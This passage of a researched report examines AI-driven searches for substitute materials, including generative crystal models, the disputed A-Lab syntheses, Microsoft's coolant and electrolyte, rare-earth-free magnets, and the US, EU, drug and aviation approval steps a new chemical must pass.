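| MatterGen | 3.0% | between 3.8% and 8.8% | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 22.4% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | between 3.8% and 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Random combinations | 1.4% | 7.6% | 0% |

Ion exchange, the oldest method other than random search, produced about three times as many stable crystals as the best generative model. With more training data, MatterGen's rate of stable crystals rose to 5.4%, still well below that of ion exchange. The generative models proposed new structural frameworks, but none of the crystals with those frameworks was stable.

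The filter helped every method, but most of the crystals that CHGNet rated as stable still failed the DFT check. Even for FTCP, which had the best result, more than three quarters failed. CHGNet's average error was 0.047 eV per atom for crystals from ion exchange but about 0.155 for those from MatterGen and CDVAE, which is more than the 0.1 eV margin that some researchers allow. Szymanski and Bartel suspect that these crystals differ too much from CHGNet's training data. If so, a surrogate is least reliable for the most original proposals, where a firm also has the least experience to rely on.

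Generative models did better when the target was a specific electronic property, the band gap. With FTCP, 61.4% of crystals came close to the target, compared with 37.2% for ion exchange, but only 3.0% of FTCP's crystals were stable. Szymanski and Bartel used MatterGen only in its basic form, so they did not test its main feature, which is steering generation toward a chosen property.

Developers of generative models report better results for their own systems. Zeni and colleagues found that MatterGen beat substitution in five-element systems while using about a seventh as many samples, but substitution did as well or better with three or four elements. *Space Group Informed Transformer for Crystalline Materials Generation* (2024) reports that its model found three times as many double perovskites, a type of crystal, as ion exchange did, using the looser 0.1 eV limit. The best method therefore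 seems to depend on the task, and ion exchange takes little enough computing to try first.

### How new are the new crystals?

In *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, Negishi and Walsh (2026) tested whether generative models find materials that ordinary element swapping would miss. They generated 10,000 crystals with each of five models and removed those that were chemically implausible or more than 0.1 eV per atom above the convex hull. They then tried to reproduce each remaining crystal by swapping elements in a similar crystal from the training data and letting the atoms settle.

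Between 81% and 92% of the generated crystals were either copies of training examples or reachable by substitution. For MatterGen, 20.5% were copies, 60.6% were reachable by substitution and 18.9% were neither. It produced no cubic crystals in the last group, although the training data cover less than 5% of the possible cubic arrangements.

Some of the unmatched crystals were not very original either. One was a known structure with a nickel atom missing, and another was two known structures stacked together. But a swap could produce all but 6.2% of a set of known crystals that the models had not trained on, so by this measure the models' crystals were slightly more original than those chemists have found. Negishi and Walsh did not compare speed, and a generative model might produce the same crystals faster than swapping.

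The lack of novelty matters less for materials substitution than for basic research. A firm that wants to remove a scarce element does not need a new arrangement of atoms, and a familiar one may be easier to make because chemists have experience with related compounds. The finding is mainly a reason to be cautious about announcements that count millions of "new" materials.

### What the objective leaves out

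Search software ranks candidates only by the properties in its objective. Mannan and colleagues argue that the leading models optimise stability and useful properties but leave environmental harm out of their objectives, training data and filters. Drug developers consider toxicity and safety at every stage, but materials researchers usually make the important design choices before doing a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental harm from the mining of its ingredients to its disposal.

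The paper's claim that current models optimise only for stability and function is too broad. Its own examples include the solvent search and ParetoGen, a system that looks for substitutes for PFAS (long-lasting fluorinated chemicals) and weighs performance against toxicity and persistence. But Mannan and colleagues are right that a low-hazard score covers only part of the harm. A candidate that ParetoGen rates as safe could still take a lot of energy to make or leave fluorinated waste. Plant-based materials are not necessarily less harmful either, as some assessments have found that the bioplastic PLA does more environmental damage than the ordinary plastic PET.

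Searches for substitutes also often ignore the supply of the new ingredients, though MatterGen is a partial exception. Zeni and colleagues used it to generate strong magnets with a low score on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the producers' percentage shares. Ten equal producers give a score of 1,000 and four give 2,500. The team aimed for 1,250, and cobalt and gadolinium, which are common in strong magnets but have supply problems, almost disappeared from the results. *DiffCrysGen* (2025) also targets magnets without rare earths. However, the concentration index describes the market before anyone switches, and many firms moving to the same replacement element could create a new shortage.

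Manufacturability is harder to include because the same composition can come from very different processes. Mannan and colleagues give the example of graphite and graphene. Both are carbon, but graphite comes from an electric furnace while graphene can be grown from a vapour, and the energy needed differs by orders of magnitude. Databases hold millions of calculated crystal structures but life-cycle data for only thousands of industrial processes. For organic chemicals, software can now estimate production inputs and waste for more than 110,000 molecules. Nothing similar exists for metals, glass or cement, so a life-cycle check would be easier to add to a search for a solvent than for a magnet.

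Mannan and colleagues propose starting with rough estimates that exclude the worst candidates and refining them as laboratory data arrive. They expect industry to adopt this in 5–10 years where regulation drives it and 10–20 years elsewhere. Until then, a person has to add these concerns to the search or leave them to the toxicity review and other checks that follow it.

### Microsoft Discovery

Language-model agents can now run several steps of the funnel in sequence. *Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery* (2025) describes ChatBattery, which uses seven agents in eight stages, including one that checks whether an idea is already in the literature. Microsoft Discovery, a commercial platform for similar work in many fields, became generally available in 2026.

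The central program of Microsoft's Discovery platform, the Discovery Engine, divides a research question into parts and assigns them to specialist agents. The agents search the literature, propose candidates and run other software, such as surrogate models and simulations on high-performance computers. A knowledge graph, the Discovery Bookshelf, stores conclusions and their supporting evidence so that agents can retrieve them in later rounds. According to Microsoft, the platform also has audit trails and checkpoints, and agents can operate laboratory equipment "under human oversight". The company does not specify which actions need a person's approval. It says its own researchers used the platform's tools to identify a coolant prototype in about 200 hours.

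*Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail who did what in one project. Microsoft staff and outside chemists wanted a better molecule for a flow battery, which stores energy in liquids. Such molecules could reduce the need for vanadium, a metal that many flow batteries use. The researchers chose a known molecular core and set targets for voltage, solubility and ease of manufacture. They also supplied the software tools and designed three specialist agents to propose molecules, score them and plan how to make them.

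The system then ran three rounds without supervision and narrowed its candidates to four. Chemists reviewed these, chose the one they thought easiest to make, and made it. The toolset contained surrogates but no physical simulation, so the process went straight from quick estimates to the laboratory. The stated targets did not include toxicity or life-cycle harm. Cheng and colleagues expect later projects to consider manufacturability more broadly.

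The voltage surrogate predicted −2.04 volts for the chosen molecule, but the laboratory measured −0.895. It was still useful for comparison because it ranked this molecule, a later redesign and the original in the right order. The researchers had included a rough measured value in their instructions, and the agent noticed that the prediction didn't match it and stopped using predicted voltage as a filter. No surrogate covered how cleanly the molecule would charge and discharge, which turned out to be the molecule's main weakness.

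The agent missed a different error. For the chosen molecule, the route-planning software returned a two-step recipe that started from the wrong molecular core. The agent flagged possible side-products and marked the route "proceed with caution". A laboratory that followed the recipe automatically would have made a different molecule.

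## Which substitutes proposed by AI have been made and tested?

At A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, software writes recipes and robots follow them, mixing and heating powders and measuring the product. An algorithm then decides whether the attempt worked and adjusts the recipe if it did not. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presented A-Lab as a way to close the gap between how fast computers can propose materials and how fast laboratories can make them.

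A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds that existed only as predictions. The team reported making 41 of them in 17 days, and 43 with human intervention. At that rate, automated laboratories might add hundreds of new compounds a year. Other chemists soon disputed the result, and their objections matter for materials substitution because they concern how to identify what a synthesis has produced.

### Did A-Lab make new compounds?

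In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new when the A-Lab paper appeared. In their view, A-Lab had misidentified the large majority, and the smaller number it had identified correctly were already known.

A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a powder and produce peaks at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. Software then performs Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the expected crystal until the calculated peaks match the measured ones. A good match does not prove that the model is right, because different structures can give nearly the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues found that in some cases the match was so poor that the model was meaningless, and that in others a known compound or a mixture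 of known compounds explained the pattern better.

The most common problem was disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random, as sodium and potassium can when their chlorides form a single crystal. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own fixed positions. In a furnace the elements often mix, and the product is then a disordered material that chemists may have described decades ago. Leeman and colleagues think this happened in two thirds of the claimed successes. X-rays cannot always distinguish the ordered material from the disordered one, because two elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them almost equally.

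They also criticise the logic of the test. A laboratory that heats elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ has to rule out a mixture of XY and XZ before it claims success, because software that looks only for signs of XYZ is likely to find some even in that mixture.

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, first raised these points on X. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that, he argued, confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. According to VentureBeat, the new evidence supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. This is only partial support because, as Leeman and colleagues explain, most methods of measuring composition average over the whole sample, so a mixture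 of known compounds could contain the right elements in the right amounts.

*Nature* later published an *Author Correction* (2026) by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. The team had re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed A-Lab's conclusion in 36 of 40 cases; the other four were inconclusive. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Szymanski and colleagues write that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

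In the correction, the A-Lab team withdraws the claim that attracted the most attention but does not accept that A-Lab misidentified most of its products, so the team and its critics still seem to disagree about that. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis, which makes it somewhat more credible. But the analysis still relies on X-ray patterns, and the critics' main objection is that these sometimes cannot distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

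A substitute doesn't have to be a new compound, but the firm using it needs to know which compound it is, because the safety data and the recipe for the next batch depend on that. If A-Lab's software misidentifies a mixture as a single compound, the firm could order the pure compound and receive something that behaves differently from the sample.

The dispute also affects the much larger lists of materials that nobody has tried to make. GNoME, a database from Google DeepMind, contains up to 2.2 million crystals that the company predicts are new and stable. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of it and noticed similar problems with disorder. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in this field, contrasts millions of predicted stable structures with only several hundred that laboratories have made.

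### Four proposed substitutes

All four materials in the table have been made as physical samples. Researchers proposed them as replacements for something already in use, whereas A-Lab's compounds had no particular intended use.

| Material | What it would replace | Candidates | Who tested it | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's coolant | Immersion coolants that contain PFAS | 367,000 | Microsoft | Prototype (2026) |
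| Microsoft and Pacific Northwest's electrolyte | Much of the lithium in a battery's electrolyte | 32 million | The national laboratory | Candidate (2025) |
| MagNex | Rare-earth magnets | Over 100 million | University of Sheffield, a partner | Related magnet work at small scale |
| Fe₃CoB₂ | Rare-earth magnets | Not stated | The researchers who developed it | Laboratory material |

The number of candidates in a search is a poor guide to how much work it took, because the count usually combines candidates assessed by quick estimates with those assessed by slow simulations.

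### Microsoft's coolant

In immersion cooling, computers sit in a bath of liquid that carries away heat but does not conduct electricity. Jason Zander, a corporate vice-president at Microsoft, told VentureBeat that he had tried a prototype eight years earlier and that it was 60–90% more efficient than air cooling. The coolants on the market were a problem because they contained PFAS, which governments are moving to restrict.

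CIOL (2025), an Indian technology news site, reports that Microsoft's John Link demonstrated the search for a replacement coolant on stage. He first asked the company's Discovery platform for a report on existing coolants, with citations he could check. He then gave it target values, such as a boiling point and a dielectric constant, which measures how a material responds to an electric field. The agents turned these into a plan for the search. Link could have changed the steps, but he decided the plan looked solid and ran it.

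Zander said the system screened 367,000 candidates, while CIOL mentions "millions of novel molecules". Both figures could be right if a quick filter removed most of the molecules before the screening Zander was referring to.

Microsoft's *Transforming R&D with agentic AI* (2025) reports that the search took about 200 hours, or a little over eight days if the computers ran continuously. Making the chosen molecule then took just under four months. Microsoft says the whole process would otherwise have taken months or years, which may be true. On these figures, though, the search took less than a tenth of the time from first query to first sample, so any further saving would have to come mainly from faster synthesis.

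Zander said that an unnamed partner made the coolant. Microsoft reports that it tested some of the coolant's main properties and that they agreed with the predictions, but it does not list the properties or give values. In the flow-battery project described earlier, the predicted voltage was wrong by more than a volt, yet the surrogate ranked the molecules correctly. A company could call that result a success or a failure, so a statement that measurements agree with predictions means little without the numbers.

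At the demonstration, Microsoft showed a video of a PC running a racing game while submerged in the coolant. The PC had no fans and did not overheat. The coolant evidently did not short-circuit the electronics, and it removed enough heat from one machine for the length of the demonstration. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since hobbyists have cooled gaming PCs in mineral oil for years. A data centre operator would also need to know how the coolant ages, whether it damages seals and cable insulation, how easily it burns and how much it costs per tonne.

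Microsoft describes the coolant as free of PFAS based on three published definitions, including those of the OECD and the US Environmental Protection Agency. A molecule can fall outside these definitions and still be harmful in some other way. If the coolant proved as harmful as the substance it replaces, or worse, it would be a regrettable substitution. Regulatory reviewers would have to examine that possibility separately.

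### Has anyone used the coolant since?

Microsoft does not seem to have published the coolant's properties or announced that any data centre uses it. When it launched the platform, it called the project "only an experiment" and said that analysis and refinement were continuing. In a 2026 post about wider access to the platform, Microsoft still described the coolant as a prototype.

There is also indirect evidence from the company's data centres. *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon, 2026) describes five cooling methods, from evaporative towers to chilled closed loops, and immersion is not among them, though the article is about water use and may leave out small trials. In 2024, Microsoft introduced a design for AI workloads that pumps water through a sealed loop directly to the chips and loses none to evaporation. The coolant,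 announced a year later, now has to compete with this design as well as with the PFAS liquids it was meant to replace.

Another firm could still find a use for the coolant. In Microsoft's announcement, Daniel Pope, the founder of Submer, which works on sustainable data centres, praised the speed and depth of the molecular screening but did not assess the coolant itself.

### The battery electrolyte of 2024

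In January 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, announced that they had used software to search for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery through which charged atoms move between the electrodes. The software cut 32 million candidates to 18, and chemists at the laboratory made and tested a material in which sodium replaces much of the lithium.

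Microsoft says that the new electrolyte uses 70% less lithium. This figure describes the material's composition, not its performance. A battery maker would also want to know how fast ions move through the material and how many charging cycles it survives. If a battery needed a much thicker layer of it, part of the lithium saving would be lost.

Sixteen months later, in its May 2025 announcement, Microsoft still called the electrolyte a candidate. It also highlighted newer work with the same laboratory on separating radioactive elements after nuclear fission. Work on the electrolyte may have continued, but a material can remain a candidate long after a successful search.

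### MagNex

The strongest permanent magnets contain rare-earth elements such as neodymium. Electric cars and wind turbines depend on them, and China dominates the supply. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus (now MatNex) announced a magnet without rare earths called MagNex. *AI helps quickly develop rare earth-free permanent magnet* repeats the company's claims that its software analysed more than 100 million compositions and that the company and its partners developed the magnet in three months. It also repeats the claim that the materials cost 20% as much as those of rare-earth magnets on the market and cause 70% less carbon emissions per kilogram.

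Some press coverage went further. The New Atlas headline *AI discovers new rare-earth-free magnet at 200 times the speed of man* would imply that conventional research takes 50 years, if it refers to those three months. The University of Sheffield's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials* gives a more modest figure for a later project with the same company, a fivefold reduction from about five years to about one.

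The claims about cost and carbon are hard to interpret because Materials Nexus does not seem to have published the magnet's strength, and a motor with weaker magnets needs more of them. Ferrite magnets, the kind found on refrigerator doors, contain no rare earths and are very cheap, but they store roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit volume as neodymium magnets.

Suppose that the cost figure also applies per kilogram and that the two kinds of magnet are about equally dense. If MagNex were as strong as a neodymium magnet, a motor maker would save the full 80% on materials and 70% on carbon. If it were a third as strong, the motor would need three times as much magnet, so the materials would cost 60% as much as those for neodymium magnets and cause 90% of the emissions. If it were a tenth as strong, the materials would cost twice as much and cause three times the emissions. The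 extra weight and size would also be a disadvantage in a car. All of these cases are consistent with the published claims. The figures cover only materials and leave out the cost of melting, heat treatment and shaping.

### What happened next in Sheffield

The later project, DREAM, ran for a year and was funded by Innovate UK, a government agency. Every three months, the company's software produced a shortlist of alloys. Researchers in Sheffield made them, measured their structures and magnetic properties, and returned the results to improve the next predictions. This is a better method than a single search followed by a single sample, because failed predictions can be used to correct the model. The software also suggested how to process each alloy, which reduced the number of unsuccessful attempts.

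In the last three months, the partners 3D-printed a small demonstration version of the leading alloy. They plan to scale up the most promising composition. The university's researchers measured magnetic values, but its account does not include them or make clear whether the leading alloy is MagNex or a successor.

The Sheffield team has the equipment to test magnets properly, including a SQUID magnetometer, a very sensitive instrument for measuring magnetism. But the team also helped develop the alloys, so its measurements are not an independent check. If the team published them, a motor maker could compare the alloys with magnets already on sale.

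### What would a published magnet look like?

Researchers found Fe₃CoB₂, a compound of iron, cobalt and boron, with the help of machine learning, then made it and measured two of its magnetic properties. Its saturation polarisation, the strongest magnetisation it can reach, is 1.39 tesla. Its anisotropy, the energy needed to turn the magnetisation away from its preferred direction, is 1.2 megajoules per cubic metre.

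Anyone can use the polarisation J to calculate an upper limit on a magnet's strength, known as the maximum energy product:

(BH)max ≤ J² ÷ 4μ₀

Here μ₀ is the magnetic constant, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ in SI units. The limit is about 384 kilojoules per cubic metre for Fe₃CoB₂ and about 510 for the main compound in neodymium magnets, which has a polarisation of about 1.6 tesla. A magnet made of the new compound could therefore be at most three quarters as strong as the best possible neodymium magnet, and real magnets of either kind fall short of their limits.

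Anisotropy determines how well a magnet resists losing its magnetisation. By a common rule of thumb, it should exceed J² ÷ μ₀ for the magnet to work in any shape, including a thin disc. For Fe₃CoB₂ this threshold is 1.54 megajoules per cubic metre, so the measured 1.2 falls somewhat short, while the neodymium compound exceeds its own threshold more than twofold. Outsiders can make this comparison only because the values are public. The developers consider Fe₃CoB₂ suitable for magnets without rare earths, but the rule of thumb suggests that it would need careful processing or a favourable shape.

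Many predictions cover only one of the properties a magnet needs. The University of New Hampshire's Northeast Materials Database, which AI helped compile from scientific papers, lists more than 67,000 magnetic materials. Its developers highlighted 25 compounds they expect to remain magnetic at high temperatures. That would be useful in a hot motor, but a compound can stay magnetic when hot and still have too little anisotropy to make a permanent magnet.

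### Iron nitride took decades

Bringing a new magnet material into production can take far longer than a three-month search. Iron nitride, which came out of conventional research, contains only iron and nitrogen, both cheap and plentiful. Japanese researchers reported in 1972 that thin films of one form of it were unusually magnetic, and other groups spent decades trying to reproduce the result reliably. A University of Minnesota group founded Niron Magnetics to commercialise the material in 2014, and the company began building its first full-scale factory in 2025.

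A faster search would have saved little of that time, because researchers already knew the composition but not how to make the right crystal form in bulk. That form breaks down well below the temperatures at which manufacturers normally fuse magnet powder into solid blocks, so Niron needed a different process, which a convex-hull calculation would not have provided.

A new magnet need not take half a century to reach the market. Neodymium magnets went on sale within a few years of their discovery in the early 1980s, partly because manufacturers could adapt existing methods. How soon a proposed magnet such as MagNex could go on sale probably depends most on whether a factory can make it with its existing equipment. Sheffield's 3D-printed demonstration starts to address this, and the software's guidance on processing may help more than another hundred million compositions would.

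### Are any of them on sale?

None of the four materials in the table has a reported commercial use. The nearest thing to a product in Microsoft's 2026 post is a cooling fan, and Microsoft doesn't mention a new material in it. Engineers who work on the company's Surface computers used PhysicsX software, through the Discovery platform, to generate and evaluate thousands of fan shapes. Microsoft says this cut weeks of simulation and set-up to days and yielded "production-ready designs".

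Syensqo, a maker of speciality chemicals, is extending the platform across its research and commercial departments after early work with it. Its chief executive, Mike Radossich, expects AI agents in research, sales and marketing to speed up development and increase revenue. Neither he nor Microsoft names a chemical that the software found and Syensqo now sells.

Companies may not announce all their successes of this kind. A chemical company that uses AI to replace one ingredient in a paint or a plastic has little reason to tell its competitors, and customers might notice only a new line on the safety data sheet. Such a replacement would most likely use an ingredient that suppliers already produce, as in the solvent blends described earlier.

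## What must a substitute pass before it is used, and who approves it?

After a chemist finds a new solvent that dissolves a paint's resin, the producer still has to test the solvent for hazards and notify regulators, and the paint factory has to try it in the paint before using it in production. Somebody with the authority to refuse has to sign off at each stage. The table shows the usual path for a new industrial chemical, although the order varies and firms often run several stages at once.

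| Stage | What people check | Who signs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Whether the substance is the right one and does the job | The chemist in charge | Days to months |
| Hazard assessment | Toxicity, fire risk, persistence in the environment | The study director for each test; a toxicologist for the whole | 90 days of dosing for a standard rat study, two years for a cancer study |
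| Regulatory notification | Whether the risk is acceptable in the expected uses | An official of the producer, then the regulator | US: 90 days in law, usually longer. EU registration: about three weeks |
| Customer qualification | Whether the substance works in the customer's product | The customer's engineers | No official figure |
| Trial production | Whether the factory gets the same result every time | Production and quality managers | No official figure |
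| Release | Whether each batch meets the specification | The quality manager | Every batch |

Better software shortens some of these stages much more than others. It can plan a toxicity study in an afternoon, but dosing the rats still takes 90 days. Paint makers leave coated panels outdoors, often for a year or more, to see whether the paint cracks or fades. According to Mannan and colleagues, predictions of long-term degradation from atomic calculations or short experiments are highly uncertain, so a firm can't safely replace the outdoor panels with a model.

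A factory avoids much of this work if it chooses a substitute already on the market. US and EU rules on new chemicals apply to substances rather than mixtures, so a blend of three existing solvents normally needs no new notification. The factory would still have to qualify the blend for its own paint.

### New chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) governs new industrial chemicals in the US. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports one, and the agency must then reach one of five conclusions about the risk (EPA, 2024). The company must submit all the data it has, but the Act doesn't prescribe a set of tests beforehand. If information is missing, EPA may use default values.

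If EPA concludes that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can sell it without restrictions. EPA issues an order or a rule if it concludes that the chemical presents or may present an unreasonable risk, that there is too little information to judge, or that production and exposure will be substantial. The order or rule can limit how people use the chemical, require tests, or ban it.

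EPA rarely refuses a new chemical outright. Its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* covers 2,299 notices completed between June 2016 and July 2025. EPA allowed 787 of the chemicals (34%) without restrictions and 1,016 (44%) with them. Companies withdrew 473 notices. EPA banned or held back 23 chemicals, and a court later overturned nine of those orders. Some of the withdrawn notices might otherwise have been refused, since a company that expects a bad result has a reason to withdraw first.

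The most common outcome is therefore permission with conditions, and a purchasing database may not show the conditions. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) reports that EPA proposed rules that month for certain chemicals it had already reviewed. Anyone planning a "significant new use" of one would have to notify the agency 90 days ahead and wait for its decision. If the paint factory's agent finds such a chemical marked "approved", it still has to check which uses the approval covers.

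### Ninety days in law

GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. Drawing on the same audit work, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the 1,163 completed reviews took 181 days or more between 53% and 90% of the time. In late May 2026, 453 notices were still pending, of which 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited for over a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026).

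The council represents chemical companies and wants faster reviews, but the official numbers also show that reviews are slow. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the whole backlog, including exemption applications, at 571 in June 2026, down from 584 in January. In the 2025 fiscal year, EPA received 154 notices and completed 135, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C's 2026 Forecast For U.S. Federal And International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (2026). At that rate, EPA would need more than three years to clear 453 notices, even if companies filed no new ones.

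People disagree about who is to blame for the delays. EDF, an environmental campaign group, argues that many of the delayed cases are waiting for industry to act. EPA's figures for July 2025 partly support this. Of 436 pending notices, a third were waiting for the company, 59 for more information and 86 for its signature on an order. The other two thirds were with the agency.

Congress has considered a draft bill, described in JD Supra's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, that would have EPA review only the uses the company names. EPA now has to consider every use it can reasonably foresee. The change would probably save time, but a solvent cleared for one sealed factory process could later turn up in a household cleaner, a use EPA would not have reviewed.

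A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, a faster route on which EPA is supposed to decide within 30 days. EPA (2025) announced that it had increased its risk assessments for these applications from 15 to 53 a month, but Beveridge & Diamond still reported missed deadlines in 2026.

AI could make the EPA's review queue longer. Microsoft's search for a coolant took about 200 hours. If many firms search that fast and file notices for what they find, the EPA will have more notices to review with the same number of assessors. Firms might respond by searching only among chemicals that regulators have already cleared, which would be sensible but less ambitious than what the software's makers advertise.

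### A coolant waiting for approval

The US chemical company Chemours has faced this wait with a finished product, an immersion cooling fluid called Opteon 2P50. The fluid boils on contact with hot electronics, condenses and runs back into the tank. Accounts of the product do not credit AI with finding it, but a coolant found by AI would face the same review if it were new to the US market.

The product passed at least one customer's tests early. In February 2026, Chemours (2026) announced that its two-phase immersion fluid had qualified for use in current servers from the French manufacturer 2CRSi. The campaign group NRDC's *Chemours and Data Centers* (2026) calls such a qualification an "official approval", but it comes from a customer checking whether the fluid damages the server and does not give anyone permission to sell the fluid in the United States.

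Chemours asked for that permission in spring 2026 and requested priority review, according to Heatmap's *Forever Chemicals Want a Piece of the Data Center Boom*. Since late September 2025, EPA has offered to move chemicals for data centres up the review queue, according to Jones Day's *EPA Prioritizes TSCA Review of New Chemicals Used in Data Centers*. Few companies took up the offer at first, and Bloomberg Law's *EPA Offer to Prioritize Data Center Chemicals Finds Few Takers* found only one chemical accepted for priority review by February 2026.

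At the end of August, McLaughlin (2026) reported for the broadcaster WRAL, in *As AI Data Centers Expand, New Cooling Chemicals Raise PFAS Concerns*, that Opteon 2P50 was still not on sale in the United States. In November, Chemours (2026) launched a range of cooling fluids under the name Faizeon, including Opteon 2P50 as Faizeon 500. The company's announcement reports no EPA decision and lists "obtaining required regulatory approvals" among the matters that remain uncertain. A buyer, or a buyer's software, could easily mistake the launch for regulatory approval.

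The review matters because the fluid's main risk would not show up in a server test. Chemours says Opteon 2P50 is not a PFAS, although its molecule has ten fluorine atoms and fits the common structural definition. The fluid breaks down in the atmosphere after about 70 days, eventually producing two small, persistent PFAS, one of which is trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Seventeen environmental groups asked EPA to refuse the fluid and objected that Chemours had blacked out much of the safety information in its public filing.

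Chemours estimates yearly emissions at no more than 2%. According to Heatmap, a tank holds about 1,270 litres, so each could lose up to 25 litres a year, or about 7,600 litres for a data centre with 300 tanks. Experts disagree about how much this matters. Mads Sulbaek Andersen, an atmospheric chemist who advises the United Nations on substitutes for ozone-depleting gases, told Heatmap that the risk from TFA is "not worth worrying about". Hans Peter Arp, an environmental chemist in Norway, is worried because TFA accumulates and nobody can remove it.

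Both could be right, since a chemical that is harmless at today's levels may become harmful if the amount keeps rising. Arp's point matters more for an approval decision than for an ordinary business choice because EPA cannot remove TFA from groundwater if the approval turns out to be a mistake, whereas the paint factory can throw away a spoiled batch.

### Registration and authorisation in the EU

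Under the EU's REACH regulation of 2006, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. If ECHA raises no objection within three weeks, the company can begin making or importing the substance.

Three weeks is much shorter than the American wait, but in that time ECHA checks only that the file is complete. It later examines only some files in depth. The company itself has to show that people can use the substance safely, and it may have spent months or years producing the data before filing. The two waiting times are therefore a poor guide to how long a new solvent takes to reach the market.

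Authorisation is much stricter and applies to substances of very high concern on a dedicated EU list. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without permission from the European Commission. ECHA's committees have ten months to give draft opinions on an application, and the Commission then decides. Applicants must analyse the alternatives, so substitution is part of the legal test.

A dispute about paint shows how hard that test can be. In 2016 the Commission authorised a company to keep selling two lead chromate pigments for uses such as road markings. Sweden objected that safer pigments were already available. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that there were no suitable alternatives, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2021. An AI system could help either side in such a case by finding possible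 replacements, but the court was concerned with whether a replacement was feasible in use, and a list of candidates cannot establish that.

### Medicines and aircraft parts

In 1937 an American drug company wanted to sell the antibiotic sulfanilamide as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved well in diethylene glycol. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, and the solvent killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

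The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts changes to an approved medicine by how much harm they could do. A change to the formula, including its inactive ingredients, generally counts as major, and the company must wait for approval. The FDA aims to decide most such applications for brand-name drugs within four months. For a moderate change, the company notifies the FDA and can often ship the product after 30 days. It lists minor changes in an annual report. The manufacturer's own quality unit must approve every change. In the EU, a named expert called a Qualified Person also certifies every batch before release.

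US aviation rules make a similar division. A new material that would noticeably affect an aircraft's strength, weight or reliability counts as a major design change, which the Federal Aviation Administration, or an engineer or organisation it has authorised, must approve. The maker of a replacement part also needs approval for both its design and its production.

The strength rules are unusually exact. For a part whose failure would cost the aircraft its structural integrity, the designer must use a strength value that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. If the engineers make no assumption about how strength varies, they can take the weakest of *n* samples as that value once

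1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which first holds at *n* = 299. With fewer samples, there is more than a 5% chance that every one of them came from the stronger 99%. Engineers can manage with fewer if they know the shape of the distribution, but they still need samples from several production batches. One excellent specimen of a new alloy, such as an automated laboratory might produce, says almost nothing about this.

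Both systems resemble approval by exception, in which the regulator or its delegate decides only the consequential changes. Classifying the changes is the difficult step, because an agent that wrongly labels a change as minor also bypasses the person who would have caught the mistake.

### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

A substitute can pass the legally required tests and still be a regrettable substitution. Bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics and food-can linings, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Manufacturers also used it to develop the print on till receipts. As concern about BPA grew, many receipt makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS) and advertised their paper as BPA-free.

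BPS and BPA are very similar molecules. Both have a pair of phenol rings, which help BPA bind to the oestrogen receptor, and they differ in the group of atoms that joins the rings. Rochester and Bolden reviewed the evidence in 2015 and found that BPS was, on average, about a third as potent as BPA in laboratory tests of oestrogenic activity. In 2023 ECHA added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern, partly because of its effects on hormones and reproduction.

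A toxicity model trained on hormone data could well have flagged BPS because it resembles BPA, but that might not have prevented the switch. Researchers had reported weak oestrogenic activity in laboratory tests by 2005, years before many manufacturers switched, and no rule made manufacturers act on the finding. Restrictions that name one chemical also encourage the use of its nearest relative, which usually fits the existing machines.

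### How accurate are toxicity models?

Progress in this field has been slower than in language models. In the Tox21 challenge of 2014, teams predicted how chemicals would behave in 12 laboratory tests, several of which involved hormone receptors. The winning system, DeepTox, scored about 0.85 on average. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active chemical above an inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. In 2025 Ebner, Klambauer and colleagues tested old and new methods on the original data. DeepTox was still among the best, and they could not tell whether the field had made substantial progress in a decade. Some of the researchers come from the group that built DeepTox, so they have an interest in the result, but they published the comparison so that others could enter their own methods.

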